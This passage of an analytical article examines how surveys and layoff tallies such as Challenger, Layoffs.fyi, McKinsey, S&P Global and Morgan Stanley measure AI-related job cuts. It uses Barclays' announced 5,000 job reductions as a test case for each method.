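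"Than people had feared" is also doubtful, because McKinsey asked what respondents expected, and a senior manager who expects AI to reduce headcount may welcome the savings. Only 13% of respondents in 2026 said that AI made them anxious about their own careers. The fears of bank clerks and junior developers could have been higher or lower than the 32%, and the survey can't show whether those fears came true.

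Barclays itself is unlikely to be one of the organisations behind the 14%. If it were, that would be another objection to using the survey to play down its cuts. McKinsey closed the survey on 8 June 2026, and by the end of that month Barclays had cut about 1,000 jobs, or 1.1% of its staff. Unless the bank had also lost many jobs to AI in the second half of 2025, an employee who answered accurately would have reported little or no change.

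The same employee's forecast for the next year is harder to guess. The 4,000 cuts planned for the second half of 2026 are 4.3% of the workforce, above McKinsey's 3% threshold. But AI alone would have to account for about 2,800 of them to reach that threshold, and Venkatakrishnan's answer to reporters weakly suggests that it accounted for fewer than 2,500. Depending on how many of the cuts the employee attributed to AI, they could belong with the 39% who expected a cut or the 43% who expected little or no change. It isn't known whether anyone at Barclays took part in the survey.

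In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 158 respondents, about 9%, worked at banks and similar institutions. They break down several other questions by industry, but not the one on headcount, so the figure for banking could be well above or below the average of 14%.

The 39% who predicted cuts are the most direct problem for anyone who wants to use the survey as reassurance. AI had changed less over the previous year than respondents expected, yet more of them than before predicted cuts. They may be wrong again, but Barclays announced its 5,000 cuts less than five months after the survey closed, and the announcement fits their forecast at least as well as it fits the 14% figure.

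The remark and the survey share the idea that AI has to wait for other work. Tinkoff and colleagues single out the 6% of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and with "significant" value. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how work was done because of AI, compared with a quarter of the rest. That resembles Venkatakrishnan's point about renewing systems first. The evidence is weak, because the group has only 92 people and they were rating their own organisations. If the idea is right, though, many of the cuts missing from the 2026 figures have been delayed until companies finish the groundwork. Barclays has spent years on its groundwork, so it may have reached that point sooner than most.

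## Whether counts of AI job losses would include Barclays

McKinsey's survey closed too early to include most of the Barclays cuts. The other well-known counts of AI job losses would mostly miss them too, because they cover only American employers, technology companies or industries other than banking. These limits are unrelated to how many jobs AI replaced at the bank. If the same methods did cover Barclays, one might record all 5,000 cuts, another might record only some of them, and another might count Barclays as a single company.

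### Challenger's tally of announcements

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce each month and sorts them by reason. Mawson gave the firm's figures up to September alongside the Barclays news, and figures for two more months have come out since. The new totals come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, the AI figures from International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026), and the May figures in the table from CME Group (2026).

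| Period in 2026 | Announced cuts | Cuts citing AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to September | 573,195 | 120,136 | 21% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The monthly share varies widely because a few large announcements can dominate it. May and November together accounted for more than 40% of the AI cuts in the first 11 months. In November, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and consumer products companies as a group announced their most cuts in any month since at least 2012. The tally counts a multi-year plan in full in the month a company announces it, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report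 July 2026* (2026). So some of November's AI cuts may not happen for years. The 21% for the year to date is a better guide than September's 9% or November's 28%.

Challenger's staff sort job cuts into categories using the reasons employers give. The resulting counts do not independently measure what caused each cut (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). Two cases from July show how Challenger sorts them. The payments company Visa attributed a 7% staff reduction to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger filed the cuts under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in New York, eliminated 12 nursing posts after adopting new software. The nurses' union said AI was replacing nurses, which the hospital called misleading. Challenger filed those cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a category for employers that give new technology as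 the main reason and only allude to AI.

### How the tally would treat Barclays

A count of job cuts by US-based employers would leave out most of Barclays' cuts because the bank is British. Challenger's tally might include some losses in its American business, since CME Group describes the tally as based on mass-layoff data from state labour departments.

Challenger attributed only 1,265 cuts to AI in October, the month Barclays made its announcement, so it can't have included the 5,000 in that category, or even the 4,000 planned for the second half of the year. If October's total left Barclays out, adding the 5,000 as AI cuts would have raised AI's share from 3% to about 13%.

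How Challenger would have classified the cuts if Barclays were American is less clear. At least three categories are plausible:

- Artificial Intelligence, because Cross linked AI directly to the reduction in developers, and Visa's explanation was not much more specific.
- Technological Update (possibly AI), because Barclays called the reductions "technology-enabled" and Venkatakrishnan mainly credited years of investment in technology.
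- Restructuring or Cost-Cutting, because the bank said it was reducing its cost base to make room for investment.

The middle option fits the programme as a whole best, although Cross did more than allude to AI. The "icing on the cake" remark could change which option someone chooses here, because a person who had read the full sentence would have a good reason not to choose AI, while one who had read only the headlines might well choose it.

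Challenger's tally counts each job cut under one reason, since the cuts listed by reason in the July report add up exactly to the total of 477,033. Challenger could perhaps split an announcement between categories if the employer supplied the numbers, but Barclays gave no number for developers. All 5,000 cuts would probably go into one category, so the AI count would rise by either 5,000 or zero. Either result would contradict the bank's own account that AI caused some of the cuts but not all.

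### Changes in what companies say

The tally also depends on how willing companies are to mention AI, which has changed. Fortune (2024) reported that Andrew Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in early 2024 that it was "certainly undercounting" AI job losses because companies preferred to avoid the headlines. By July 2026, he thought companies had gone from hedging to citing AI aggressively, because doing so can win over investors even though it puts off employees.

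The ambiguous category has shrunk, which fits his comment. Challenger put 20,219 cuts under "possibly AI" in 2025, but only 12 in the first seven months of 2026. Some of the recent growth in AI cuts may therefore come from companies being more explicit. The count of AI cuts for January to November 2026 was 160% higher than a year earlier. Adding the ambiguous cuts to the roughly 55,000 that employers openly attributed to AI in 2025 reduces the increase to about 90%, which is still large and leaves out December 2026.

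Counts of AI job cuts can also include jobs that software has not taken over. In 2024, the category included cuts that companies made to free up money for hiring people with AI skills. For example, if a company laid off a sales team to pay for AI engineers, the sales jobs would count.

### Layoffs.fyi's AI tracker

The startup founder Roger Lee has run Layoffs.fyi, a public database of layoffs at technology companies, since March 2020. It covers companies worldwide, so Barclays' location would not exclude the bank. Lee includes layoffs announced by the company, reported in the media or otherwise verified. He leaves out rumours, and says the totals are probably too low as a result.

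The site has a separate AI tracker. In October it listed 93,217 affected employees in 116 events, or about 800 per event, according to Mawson. An event can qualify because the company is replacing people with AI or raising money to invest in AI, or because AI has disrupted its market. The attribution can come from the company or a media report.

These criteria are loose enough to include some cuts that have little to do with automation. The Irish Times (2026) reports that the software company Atlassian said cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI". Meta cut about 1,000 jobs from its metaverse division in January as it moved money into AI devices. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the newspaper that he had seen no compelling evidence that such companies were automating much work, and that many of the announcements were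 meant to impress investors.

Barclays would probably meet the AI criteria easily, because several newspapers linked its cuts to AI and the bank was cutting costs partly to fund investment that included AI. But Lee's tracker covers technology companies, so it should record none of the bank's 5,000 cuts. If Lee dropped the industry restriction, the tracker would probably list all 5,000, because it counts everyone affected by an event and Barclays has published no smaller number for AI. Many of the developers Barclays is cutting may do much the same work as developers at a software company, whose job losses would count.

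### Asking finance chiefs

Surveys can capture job cuts that companies never announce. Angelo (2026), in *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, describes a survey of 750 finance chiefs at American companies, published as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Scaling the answers up to the whole economy gives an estimate that AI would remove 0.4% of jobs in 2026, or about 502,000 of 125 million.

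In this survey, the finance chief decides what caused a job cut, and usually knows the budget behind it. Executives also have less reason to impress investors or reassure staff when answering a researcher than when giving a results speech. The main weakness is that the survey measured plans, and Angelo was writing about them in March. Plans can change quickly, as they did at Barclays, where the restructuring bill for 2026 seems to have roughly doubled during the year. The same paper found that executives perceived larger productivity gains from AI than the researchers could measure, so some of the planned cuts may have been based on savings that had not yet appeared.

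The survey covered American companies, so it would leave out Barclays as a group. Of the methods discussed here, though, a survey is the most likely to produce the number of AI-related cuts, which Barclays has not published. If Cross answered a similar survey, she would have to estimate that number, and her estimate would presumably be more than zero and less than 5,000.

### Asking workers

Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross in Massachusetts, asked employees instead. *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) reports a YouGov poll of 1,250 American workers, conducted between 30 July and 4 August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% had received a promotion they connected with it.

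The poll covered only people who had a job at the time, so it missed anyone who had lost one to AI and not found another, which probably makes the 3% too low. But 3% of 1,250 is fewer than 40 people, and if a dozen of them misunderstood the question or wrongly blamed AI, the true figure would be about 2%. The respondents had also chosen to join YouGov's online panel, so they may differ from other workers.

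Employees may not know why their jobs were cut. A Barclays developer might blame AI because colleagues now use a coding assistant, when the real reason was that the bank had switched off the system the developer maintained. A call-centre worker might blame a reorganisation that managers had planned around an AI tool. If Dixon surveyed everyone leaving Barclays, the poll would count some of the 5,000 as AI job losses, but that number could be quite different from Cross's estimate. In practice the poll would include almost none of them, because it covered only the United States and ended before most of the cuts.

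### Counting companies instead of jobs

S&P Global, a financial data company, asked businesses whether AI had increased or reduced their workforce over the previous 12 months. De Lima, Johnston and Malin report the results as a net balance, the percentage of businesses that added staff because of AI minus the percentage that cut staff because of it. The balance was −5 points worldwide, −6 in the UK and −8 among large companies.

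A balance of −5 means that the percentage of businesses cutting staff was five points higher than the percentage adding staff. It could mean that 5% cut staff and none added any, or that 25% cut and 20% added. The size of each change doesn't affect the balance, so −5 does not mean that 5% of jobs disappeared. If Barclays took part, it would count as one business with a smaller workforce, whether AI had removed 50 of its jobs or all 5,000. A ten-person firm that hired one AI specialist could cancel out Barclays' cut, unless S&P Global gives larger companies more weight.

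The survey is more useful for showing which kinds of company expect cuts. For the year ahead, large companies had a balance of −13 points, while small and medium-sized ones had slightly positive balances. Barclays fits that pattern. De Lima and colleagues also warn against blaming AI whenever a workforce shrinks. Of the 1,200 large companies in one S&P share index, 83% had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, far more than AI seems able to explain.

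### Morgan Stanley's 8%

Morgan Stanley's estimate of an 8% net loss among British companies already using AI is much higher than the others. Those companies lost 23% of their jobs over 12 months and made new hires equal to 15%, ITPro reports. The net loss was 7% in Japan and 4% in both Germany and Australia, while American companies had a net gain of 2%.

The survey would not include Barclays because it covered cars, healthcare equipment, consumer staples and retail, property, and transport. Its British average was an 8% job loss, which would be about 7,400 jobs at Barclays. The bank would therefore be below that average even if AI had caused all 5,000 cuts.

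That is a reason to doubt that the 8% applies more widely. Companies that adopted AI early may differ from the rest, and a bank or a law firm may use it differently from a car maker. The gross figures, which put AI job losses at nearly a quarter of all jobs in one year, are also surprisingly large. Some respondents may have included ordinary departures and replacements. If so, the net figure could partly reflect weak trading or higher employment costs. The wording of the question would help to settle this, but ITPro does not give it.

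### How AI can lead the tally and still remove few jobs

AI was the most commonly cited reason for job cuts in Challenger's tally for January to September, yet the finance chiefs expected it to remove only 0.4% of jobs. These results are compatible because Challenger's 21% is a share of announced cuts, while the 0.4% is a share of all jobs.

Most job losses in the United States are never publicly announced. Between 1.5 million and 1.8 million American workers lose their jobs in a typical month, according to an Oxford Economics analysis reported by Fortune (2026). At that rate, 16 million to 20 million would have lost their jobs between January and November 2026. The 692,510 cuts in Challenger's tally equal about 4% of that number, and the 142,393 for which employers cited AI equal less than 1%. AI can therefore be the leading reason for announced cuts and still be a minor cause of job loss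 overall.

In absolute terms, the surveys point to more AI job losses than the tally. The 142,393 cuts are about 0.1% of the 125 million jobs in the finance-chief study, or roughly a quarter of the cuts the finance chiefs planned for the year. The gap is wider for the workers' poll. Its 3%, applied to 125 million jobs, would mean 3.75 million people since 2023, but employers had cited AI in only 214,218 announced cuts over that period, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The 3.75 million figure is crude because it rests on so few people, but unannounced cuts could explain part of the difference.

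Whether AI is the "leading reason" also depends on how Challenger draws its categories. Through July, Challenger counted 112,713 cuts under AI, 90,075 under market and economic conditions, and 34,702 under cost-cutting. If it had combined the last two, they would have totaled 124,777 and AI would have ranked second. Even with these categories separate, AI ranked second in November, with 28% of cuts against a third for market and economic conditions, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

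AI's share of job cuts can also rise when other cuts fall. Employers announced 41% fewer cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier, largely because the large government reductions of 2025 had ended. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the same number of AI cuts would have made up 12% of it instead of 21%.

The remaining differences come mostly from who judges the cause and what they count. AI washing would inflate a tally of public statements more than a confidential survey. Neither the S&P Global balances nor McKinsey's 14% are shares of jobs. Morgan Stanley's figures are the hardest to reconcile with the rest, but they cover only companies already using AI in a few industries. None of the methods applies the counterfactual test.

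The table shows how each method would treat the 5,000 cuts, both under its actual rules and if its rules on country, industry and dates did not exclude Barclays.

| Method | Unit counted | Barclays under the actual rules | Barclays if eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger tally | Announced job cuts, by stated reason | None under AI, except possibly some US posts | Probably all 5,000 or none |
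| Layoffs.fyi AI tracker | Employees affected by technology layoffs linked to AI | None | Probably all 5,000 |
| Finance-chief survey | Jobs that companies plan to cut because of AI | None | The part the finance chief attributes to AI |
| YouGov poll | Employed people who say they lost a job to AI | Almost none | Those who blame AI and have found new work |
| S&P Global survey | Businesses, as a net balance | At most one business | One business |
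| Morgan Stanley survey | Jobs lost minus new hires | None | The net change the bank attributes to AI |
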